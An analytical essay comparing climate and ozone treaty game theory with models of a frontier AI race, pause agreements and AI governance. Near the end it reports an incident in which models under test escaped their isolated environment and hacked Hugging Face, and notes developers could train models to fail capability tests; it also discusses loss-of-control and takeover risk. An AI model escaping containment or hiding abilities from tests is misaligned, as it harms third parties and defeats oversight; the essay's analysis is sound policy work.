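These figures come from the report's executive summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints. Even the easier goal would take roughly twice the cuts governments have promised. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Governments are also not on course to keep their promises. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) puts warming at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep every pledge.

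Barrett's theory fits this record fairly well. The Kyoto Protocol placed heavy demands on a few countries and lost some of them, while nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, which requires little. The theory explains less well why 63 countries cut their emissions at all. UNEP finds that climate policies have had real effects, and that solar and wind power have repeatedly outpaced the most optimistic forecasts. Growth in world emissions has slowed to 0.8% a year since 2016. Emissions in 2025 were about level with 2024, though the measurements are too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked.

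### The American withdrawals

The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, has now left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump withdrew in his first term, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021 with a pledge to cut emissions by 50% to 52%, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Trump gave notice again on his return to office, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. He has also begun to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention on which the Paris Agreement rests. That withdrawal will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

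Legally, the United States only had to give one year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Other countries have not used the withdrawal as an excuse to leave. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, reported that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the American reversals.

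The United States sent no official delegation to the climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Members of Congress and state governors went anyway and promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. The summit failed to agree on its main text. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected a draft that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. About 80 countries did sign a voluntary target to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. Governments that want to move faster can do so in smaller groups, but the full membership decides by consensus and rarely agrees on much.

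### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most successful environmental treaty. Refrigerators and spray cans used gases called CFCs, which drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The ozone layer is as much a global public good as the climate, yet nearly every country joined the protocol, and they have phased out almost all the gases it first covered.

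One reason was that the protocol banned members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later from importing products that contained them. Barrett considers this the crucial difference from Kyoto. In the ten-country example, a country always saves 3.5 by not cutting, so any penalty above 3.5 would lead every country to join. But a trade ban hurts more when more countries apply it. Suppose each member's ban costs an outsider 0.5 and the member nothing. Five members can then impose a penalty of only 2.5, which is too small, but eight can impose 4, which is enough to make the last two join. The protocol reduced the risk of starting with too few members by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

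The other reason was that substitutes turned out to be cheap. Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* cites an American government estimate that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, came to about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States was therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, since the benefits of its own cuts were some 65 times the cost.

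Poorer countries had less to gain, so the Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their additional costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. The ban on trade with non-members probably mattered most for countries like these, because it stopped them from staying out and selling CFCs to everyone else. For the richest countries, the low cost of giving up CFCs may have been enough reason to join.

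Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs were. They still supply most of the world's energy, and almost every traded product involves some emissions, so a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would cover nearly all trade. Cheap solar and wind power have made fossil fuels easier to replace in electricity generation, but replacing them in steel, cement and aviation is still much harder.

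### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed the penalty that Kyoto lacked. A group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price, the amount a polluter pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to make staying outside the club expensive.

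Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no effective club survived. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent attracted nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff could not sustain a broad club. This is because the cost of cutting emissions grows faster than the carbon price, while the damage from a given tariff stays roughly the same. If each further tonne costs steadily more to cut than the one before, the total cost rises with the square of the price, so going from $25 to $100 makes membership sixteen times as expensive.

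A threat to impose tariffs is also more believable than a threat to stop cutting emissions. Large importers often gain a little from tariffs because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business, so members would have some reason to follow through. The weak point is retaliation, which Nordhaus's model leaves out. His tariff would also break existing trade rules unless governments changed them. The club also needs enough large economies at the start. Without the United States and China, it would control much less of world trade, and either country could retaliate heavily.

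### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has tried a narrower version. Its factories must hold permits for the carbon they emit, and importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have been liable for a matching charge since January 2026. If a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions and permits cost €75 a tonne, the full charge is €150. European producers still receive many of their permits free, so importers start at 2.5% of the full charge, or €3.75, and the rate rises to 100% in 2034.

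Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home from the European charge. This gives other governments a reason to introduce a carbon price, so that they collect the money instead of the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. The European charge was probably one influence on these decisions, but both governments had been working on carbon markets for years.

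The charge is at best a partial test of Nordhaus's theory. It covers only a handful of products, so a country that does nothing about climate change can keep selling Europe everything else without penalty. A steel company can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and its dirtiest elsewhere. The charge protects European industry from being undercut, but it is a weak punishment for free-riding.

The EU's charge has still caused plenty of anger. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that developing countries complained at the summit about such one-sided trade measures. Their publisher, the Third World Network, is an advocacy group critical of the EU, but the objection is serious because a charge that treats all steel alike also falls on countries that did little to cause climate change and have less money to modernise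 their factories. The Montreal Protocol combined its trade ban with money for poorer members, while the EU has no comparable fund tied to its charge.

### The rival diagnosis

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that conflict within countries explains climate policy better than free-riding between them. Climate policy creates losers, such as coal miners and oil companies, and winners, such as makers of wind turbines. Governments act when the winners have more political power, and stop or reverse course when the losers do.

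Their main evidence is that governments do not seem to watch each other as closely as free-rider theory implies. If countries cut emissions on condition that others do the same, they should cut less when a large country drops out. Yet after President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, the EU, Japan and Russia all ratified it. Policy often follows elections instead. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later, after a change of government, and the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement as presidents changed.

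Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the free-rider model does not predict this kind of tit-for-tat. In the ten-country example, a country outside the treaty loses 3.5 by cutting emissions whether none or all nine of the others cut, so it has no reason to change its policy when another country drops out. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts against the idea that treaties work by reciprocal threats, but it does not show that countries have no incentive to free-ride.

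The two explanations also overlap. A coal company finds it easier to lobby against a carbon tax because voters at home pay the whole cost and get only a fraction of the benefit. If a country kept all ten units of benefit from its own cut, far more of its citizens would have reason to support the cut, and the company would probably lose more often. Free-riding is therefore part of why the losers from climate policy win so many domestic fights.

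Domestic political conflict can lead more countries to sign a treaty. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model politicians who want sustainable policies in the future but are tempted to spend and consume while in office. A treaty lets them commit themselves and their successors. More countries sign in this model than in the standard one, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The United States has such politics, but it also shows the idea's limits, because a treaty that a successor can leave on a year's notice is a weak commitment.

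Domestic conflict better explains when a particular country acts, while free-riding better explains why nearly all countries do too little. If free-riding is the main problem, governments need penalties for countries that stay out, as in the Montreal Protocol or Nordhaus's proposed climate club, but if the main problem is domestic conflict, they should compensate miners and build up clean industries that will defend the policy after the next election. Cheaper clean technology helps in either case, and it has probably done more to slow emissions than any penalty so far.

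In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect companies and governments to free-ride on AI safety much as countries do on climate. But a country that holds back on AI may also give a rival a lasting lead, which changes the payoffs.

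## Why restraint on AI is a different game from cutting emissions

A country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage from its emissions (a tenth in Barrett's ten-country model). A developer that lost control of a very powerful AI system would be among the victims and could lose everything it hoped to gain, so it has a selfish reason for restraint that a polluter lacks. But the developer also stands to gain far more from going ahead than a polluter gains from cheap energy.

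### Four differences

| | Cutting emissions | Restraining frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm of defecting | Mostly other countries and later generations | Everyone, including the defector, if it loses control of its system |
| What the defector gains | Cheaper energy and some extra industry | Commercial leadership and possibly a lasting military lead |
| How many actors matter | Dozens of large emitters | Two countries and perhaps ten companies |
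| Whether play repeats | Every year, through decisions a government can revise | Many rounds so far, but one side might win for good |

AI should be easier to restrain than emissions because the danger is shared and there are few players, but harder because the prize is so large and there may be a final round. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the prize outweighs everything else. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his 2024 argument that any treaty would be unstable because a country a few months behind might never catch up. He suggests that climate treaties have gone poorly, even though he considers climate a far easier problem.

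*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) also compares AI with fishing. Countries that overfish destroy the stock, so cheating becomes less profitable each year, and everyone can see why. They also deal with each other again every season, so they can punish one another. An AI lead, however, may grow with time, and rivals can't easily see it. According to the essay, climate cooperation should also become easier as the damage mounts, but world emissions are still not clearly falling, so any such effect has been slow. The essay also notes that if racing makes a developer likely to lose control, the benefits of winning are partly illusory and the incentives change.

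### A two-player race

Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If one wins the race and keeps control of its system, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each averages 0 as long as the winner keeps control. If the winner fails to keep control, both get −90.

Assume first that one racer brings a 5% chance of catastrophe and two racers bring 8%, because competition makes both less careful. The expected payoffs are:

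racing alone = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5

pausing alone = 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 90 = −14

both racing = 0.92 × 0 − 0.08 × 90 = −7.2

If its rival pauses, a country gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets −7.2 by racing and −14 by pausing. Each country therefore races no matter what the other does, and both end up with −7.2 when they could have had 0 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the emissions model.

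Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one racer and 25% with two:

racing alone = 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 90 = −10

pausing alone = 0.80 × (−10) − 0.20 × 90 = −26

both racing = 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 × 90 = −22.5

If its rival pauses, a country now does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 0 rather than −10. If its rival races, it still does slightly better by racing. This is a stag hunt, a game in which restraint is each side's best choice if and only if it expects restraint from the other. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone.

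The game changes at the point where racing alone is worth nothing. If winning is worth W and catastrophe costs D, that happens when the chance of catastrophe is:

p = W / (W + D)

Here the threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The LessWrong essay derives this formula from a similar game, in which the danger is the same with one racer or two. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to make the game a stag hunt. The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who claimed that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks winning is at least as good as catastrophe is bad.

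The payoff for losing does not appear in the formula, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares pausing with racing alone. But that payoff matters to a country that doubts its rival will pause. In the 20% and 25% case, pausing is the better bet if the country thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival will pause. If the penalty for losing is 30 instead of 10, that minimum rises to 55%. The minimum also rises as the danger falls towards the point where the game changes. With chances of disaster of 12% and 15%, and the penalty back at 10, it is 75%.

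This explains how fear of coming second can drive a race that would probably ruin the winner too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that situation. Inspectors would also have a different job in a stag hunt. They would mainly have to reassure each side that the other has really stopped, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they have to catch cheats so that someone can punish them.

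### What each side believes

Nobody knows the true chance of catastrophe, so governments will act on their own estimates. Suppose one government puts the chances at 5% and 8%, and the other at 20% and 25%. The confident government races whatever its rival does. The worried one would join a mutual pause, but it knows its rival will race, and it expects −22.5 from racing too and −26 from holding back alone. Both therefore race, and the worried government expects a much worse result than the confident one does. An agreement requires both governments to be worried and each to know that the other is.

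Several people building frontier AI have said they are worried. According to the LessWrong essay, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover or similar disaster at 10% or more, Altman has called it "not zero", and Hassabis thinks it is probably not negligible. Ten per cent is exactly the turning point in the worked game, but that point could easily shift with how much a leader values winning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an individual leader might hope to escape ageing and death through superintelligence. A leader who valued winning at 90 would race alone at any risk below 50%.

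Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study what happens when one country is ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad the two governments think a loss of control would be. If both consider it bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they face the stag hunt. If they consider it less bad still and are nearly level, both race. If one is further ahead, its lead is large enough for it to pause, but the laggard races because the pause gives it a rare chance to overtake. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when there is some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

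Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards a pause because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But much of this evidence comes from American voters and from researchers. We can learn little from it about what leaders in Beijing believe, and an agreement to pause would depend on them too.

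### Race models

The worked game gives each side only two choices. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman instead let each team choose how careful to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

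The full-information version is easy to solve for two teams. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and let e measure enmity, the share of the value that a team loses if its rival wins safely. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of up to:

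s = Δ / e, with a maximum of 1

A leading team with an advantage of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. Adding teams can increase the risk, since the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

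That last result would count against an agreement to share information about training runs, but it depends on each team choosing its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing research and preparation by institutions, advances steadily in the background. If the more capable firm gets ahead of this threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow as the gap widens. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises.

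Both firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high, stopping to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects from the other. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps if rivals have time to respond to what they learn. If they have already committed themselves, they mainly learn how much safety they must give up to win.

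Safety research can also encourage racing. Suppose researchers reduce the chances of catastrophe in the worked game from 20% and 25% to 5% and 8%. If the two countries were already racing, each country's payoff rises from −22.5 to −7.2. If they were pausing, each now has a reason to race, and both payoffs fall from 0 to −7.2. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect: lowering the danger at a given distance above the threshold favours racing. But making safety advance faster favours pacing, presumably because a firm that pauses doesn't have to wait as long.

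Stafford and colleagues (2022) model a related choice, in which each side can learn more about a risky technology by waiting to use it. Each side has a reason to wait if research will make the technology much safer next year and its rival also waits, but research that makes it slightly safer today mostly removes a reason to hold back.

### Whether a decisive lead ends the game

In Barrett's model, the threat of later punishment can hold a small group together. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another forum essay, argues that this threat cannot work for superintelligence, because once one side has a lead that nobody can overcome, there is no later round in which to punish it. The essay adds that secret AI research can look like ordinary software work, so inspectors could never rule out cheating. It concludes that a country that wants to minimise its worst possible regret should race, because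 a country that pauses might be permanently subordinated, while one caught cheating faces only sanctions or an attack.

One reader replied that whoever cheats on a pause may also lose, since their AI might escape their control. A pause also gives researchers time to reduce that risk, and governments could monitor the pause by stopping construction of advanced chip factories and giant data centres. The essay's author accepted that the risk of losing control would make winning a gamble, but still thought nobody could verify a pause, because a breakthrough might not need more chips.

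The worked game suggests that the reader is right about the payoffs. With chances of 20% and 25%, the worst regret is 3.5 for pausing (the difference between −26 and −22.5) and 10 for racing, so the essay's own rule favors pausing. With chances of 5% and 8%, the worst regret is 6.8 for pausing and zero for racing, so the rule favors racing. The essay's conclusion depends on the claim that winning is worth more than the risk it carries, which is the main point in dispute. The essay's reasons for doubting verification are stronger, since better methods will make small hidden sites more useful.

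Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, give the decisive event a place in the mathematics. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Any acceleration costs both countries c. They face a prisoner's dilemma if:

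(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is below 16, both countries accelerate. If it is above 16, two outcomes can be stable, one in which both keep a normal pace and one in which both accelerate.

The study then lets the countries collect returns from ordinary AI in every round before AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns when both keep to the normal pace, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, a mutual normal pace holds when:

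((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

If c is 7, the second bracket equals 9. C then has to exceed F by more than 1 if there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive this round, and by more than 9 if that chance is 50%. So cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, provided c is below 16.

In practice F is probably larger than C, since a developer with a better model usually wins customers. That can undermine restraint even in a stag hunt. If c is 20, the bracket equals −4. With a 90% chance of no AGI this round, a normal pace then fails if accelerating alone earns more than an extra 0.44 per round. Commercial profits could therefore keep countries racing when they would otherwise prefer to stop.

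Even in a contest that may end for good, rivals can respond to cheating in the earlier rounds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause between two countries holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time runs out sooner when their capabilities are more alike. It also depends on how large a decisive lead must be, which is uncertain. Critics of racing include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025), whom Roussel and colleagues credit with important challenges to the idea that the winner gains a decisive advantage.

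In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes reducing the reward for cheating directly, through a public norm that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. He hopes that a future superintelligence would enforce the norm, so a cheater would have to worry about being punished by the system it built. This is hard to rely on, because it works only if the system understands the norm, cares about it and is free to act against its owner.

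### How easily the main players could agree

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that coordination is as difficult as people assume. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge danger while building it. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them was on a world-champion team in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She asks whether they would really fail to get other people's cooperation or work out the policing if they decided together to pause. She also sees no obvious reason why they could not approach China's leader.

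Part of this happened five months later, in September, when Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that OpenAI promised to follow.

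However, the executives did not agree to stop. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. On 29 September, six leading companies signed a White House accord, whose terms *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord provides for safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed.

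Grace was right that the leading figures could reach a common position quickly, which is much harder in climate talks, where nearly two hundred governments have to agree. But she seems to have underestimated how much the executives depend on others. An executive who stops may lose investors, staff and government support, while one who only calls for everyone to slow down risks much less.

### The Tragedy Index

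A much gloomier assessment comes from Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, who compares coordination problems by giving each a score, the Tragedy Index. He rates five conditions: the number of actors, the harm each does to others, the strength of the incentive to defect, the size of the collective loss and the difficulty of enforcement. A low rating counts as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000. The index is the fifth root of the product. AI gets two high ratings and three extreme ones:

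(1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000)^(1/5) = 3,981

On Dasdan's index, climate change, the nuclear security dilemma and bank runs each score 1,000. AI scores four times as high, though Dasdan describes the difference as orders of magnitude. Raising any rating by one step multiplies the index by about 1.6, so AI is three steps above climate change in total. Dasdan chose all the ratings by judgement and calls the index a heuristic. The AI score is also for transformative breakthroughs. A footnote puts today's competition at about 1,000, although the ratings it lists give 1,585.

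Some of the AI ratings look too high. Dasdan gives AI the same rating as climate change for the number of actors, although two countries have most of the world's AI compute. He also treats enforcement as structurally impossible, partly because developers can conceal training, but the largest training runs use so much power that satellites can find the sites. If AI had the nuclear ratings for these two conditions, low for actors and high for enforcement, its score would fall to exactly 1,000.

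The bigger problem is that the index assumes each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do. Dasdan's rule gives a score of zero to any case that lacks even one of the five conditions, so an AI stag hunt would score zero. The index also rises with the size of the collective loss, but in the worked game a larger loss makes restraint easier, because the racer shares it. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 90 to 990 lowers the risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt from 10% to 1%. The Tragedy Index is a useful list of obstacles, but it can't settle whether AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons or emissions.

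### Where the climate comparison still holds

An actor gains more than it loses from restraint only when its own conduct puts it in serious danger, and many harms from AI do not meet that condition. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom sorts the ways technology could devastate civilisation by who would cause the damage and why. His categories help separate AI problems that resemble climate change from those that do not.

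| Bostrom's class | His example | Closest AI case | Main incentive problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0: a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | A leading developer loses control of its system | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, depending on the believed risk |
| Type-1: small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make at home | A terrorist uses a widely available model to design a pathogen | Whoever spreads the tool bears little of the harm |
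| Type-2a: a few powerful actors gain by causing devastation | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A state uses a decisive AI lead against its rivals | Fear of being second |
| Type-2b: many actors each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Scams, minor cyberattacks and other harms that accumulate | Free-riding |

The climate comparison fits the accumulating harms best. A company that sells a slightly less safe model gets all the revenue, while the extra fraud it enables falls mostly on people who are not its customers. A developer that publishes its weights has a similar incentive, because it gains users and prestige while strangers bear most of the risk of misuse by small groups. But misuse is worse than emissions in one respect, because a single release can undo the caution of every other developer, so the result depends, in Barrett's terms, on the weakest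 contributor.

Skimping on safety is partly a free-rider problem even at the frontier. If three laboratories would all suffer in the same catastrophe, one that slows down bears all the losses from its delay but shares the benefit with the other two. Gan, an economist, tries to separate this effect from the contest to come first. In his model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

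The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk and free-riding for 35%, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the effects. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, free-riding accounts for 56%. By these estimates, the climate comparison captures between a third and a little over half of the problem. They are very rough, because Gan assumes the laboratories' speed and adjusts the strength of the contest to match it. He also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

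Companies that are behind have an extra reason to put less effort into safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged chose the faster, unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponents' latest moves. An experimental game is weak evidence about laboratories or governments, but the result fits the case Roussel and colleagues describe, in which the leader pauses and the laggard does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and moves staff and computing power away from it.

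States outside the leading group are much like small polluters. Suppose 50 of them can each gain 0.5 by hosting lightly supervised data centres, and each site adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in which every country would lose 90. The host's own expected loss is 0.001 × 90, or 0.09, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead. If all 50 do the same, the combined chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, and each has an expected loss of about 4.4 in return for a gain of 0.5. The catastrophe is as bad as in the two-player race, but each host adds too little to the risk for fear of it to deter anyone. Even if the United States and China trusted each other enough to pause, they would still need payments or penalties to bring these states in, as the Montreal Protocol did.

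## Features of AI that fit neither precedent

Five features of AI have no close parallel in nuclear nonproliferation or climate coordination, although AI chips resemble uranium in some ways and careless model releases resemble emissions. One model can do both good and harm, its abilities grow in small steps, they grow fast, it helps to build its successor, and it may act against its owner. Each feature would make an agreement harder to write, even between governments that wanted one.

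### One model for every purpose

Harmful uses of AI are harder to isolate than bomb material or carbon emissions. Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its enrichment. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source, so a government can charge one price for all of it. But an AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help someone make a poison. The amount a model is used is also a poor measure of harm, because one useful answer about a pathogen can do more damage than a million answers about spreadsheets.

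Even military uses of AI don't always involve a weapon. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. A ban on AI weapons would not have covered this use, because the analyst was only drafting a document.

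In a June 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to nuclear-style governance of AI on three grounds. First, most uses of AI will be commercial or, in the armed forces, tasks such as supporting decisions, whereas the most important strategic use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Second, they describe nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get, and they argue that AI has no input that sellers can reliably withhold. Third, even a crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They recommend relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

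The point about general use is the strongest of these. The point about inputs is only partly right, since export controls have kept China far behind in computing power despite the smuggling. Horowitz and Kahn also compare the help AI might give weapon-makers to the help they might get from more physics PhDs, whom nobody regulates like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help, whereas anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a downloaded model.

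Existing regulators would also miss harm that happens before a product reaches any industry. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which models the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No medical or aviation regulator had any role at that stage. Klonick points out in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover a laboratory's internal use of its own models.

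Historians dispute how clear the line between peaceful and military nuclear work was. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that "hard lines" separate the two, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing. They see no such line in AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. Röhrlich also thinks governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones.

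The record mostly supports Röhrlich. France and Japan have reprocessed used fuel to make more reactor fuel, although reprocessing separates plutonium that could be used in bombs. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Iran has long insisted that the NPT gives it a right to enrich uranium, and governments negotiated the 3.67% enrichment limit in its 2015 nuclear deal.

Negotiators could bargain over a limit for AI too, but they would have no measurement like uranium enrichment levels for enforcing it. The most practical substitute is to control who uses a model and for what, for example by checking customers' identities and giving vetted researchers wider access. These controls work only while the developer keeps the model's weights private.

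### Drawing a line without a detonation

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the first nuclear test, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, "a world-changing moment". Climate change has no such moment, but governments can measure it in tonnes of emissions and degrees of warming, and they have agreed to aim for limits of 1.5°C and 2°C. AI ability also increases gradually, but it has no agreed unit. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning a laboratory experiment.

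It is hard to say when a model "can" do even a single task. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. It has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an 87% chance in a hundred. The same model is therefore more dangerous when an attacker has the budget for more attempts.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. A treaty that banned models scoring above 80% would have to specify the set-up, and developers would argue about which one was fair.

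Governments could define a forbidden model by the compute used to train it or by its results on tests:

| | Compute limit | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer is known | Before training starts | During training at the earliest |
| What an inspector needs | A count of chips and the time they ran | Access to the model, and skill in getting its best performance |
| How it ages | The same compute buys more ability each year | The level stays fixed, but models outgrow easy tests |
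| How a developer could evade it | Use more efficient methods, or distil another model | Train the model to fail the test |
| Typical error | Catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones | Misses abilities that nobody thought to test |

The Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses in both compute limits and capability tests. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, so a compute limit would hardly have distinguished them. Capability tests did better. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, finds that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. But these tests do not show what a model will do unasked. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make it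 more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Testers would therefore have to examine how a developer runs its models, as well as the weights.

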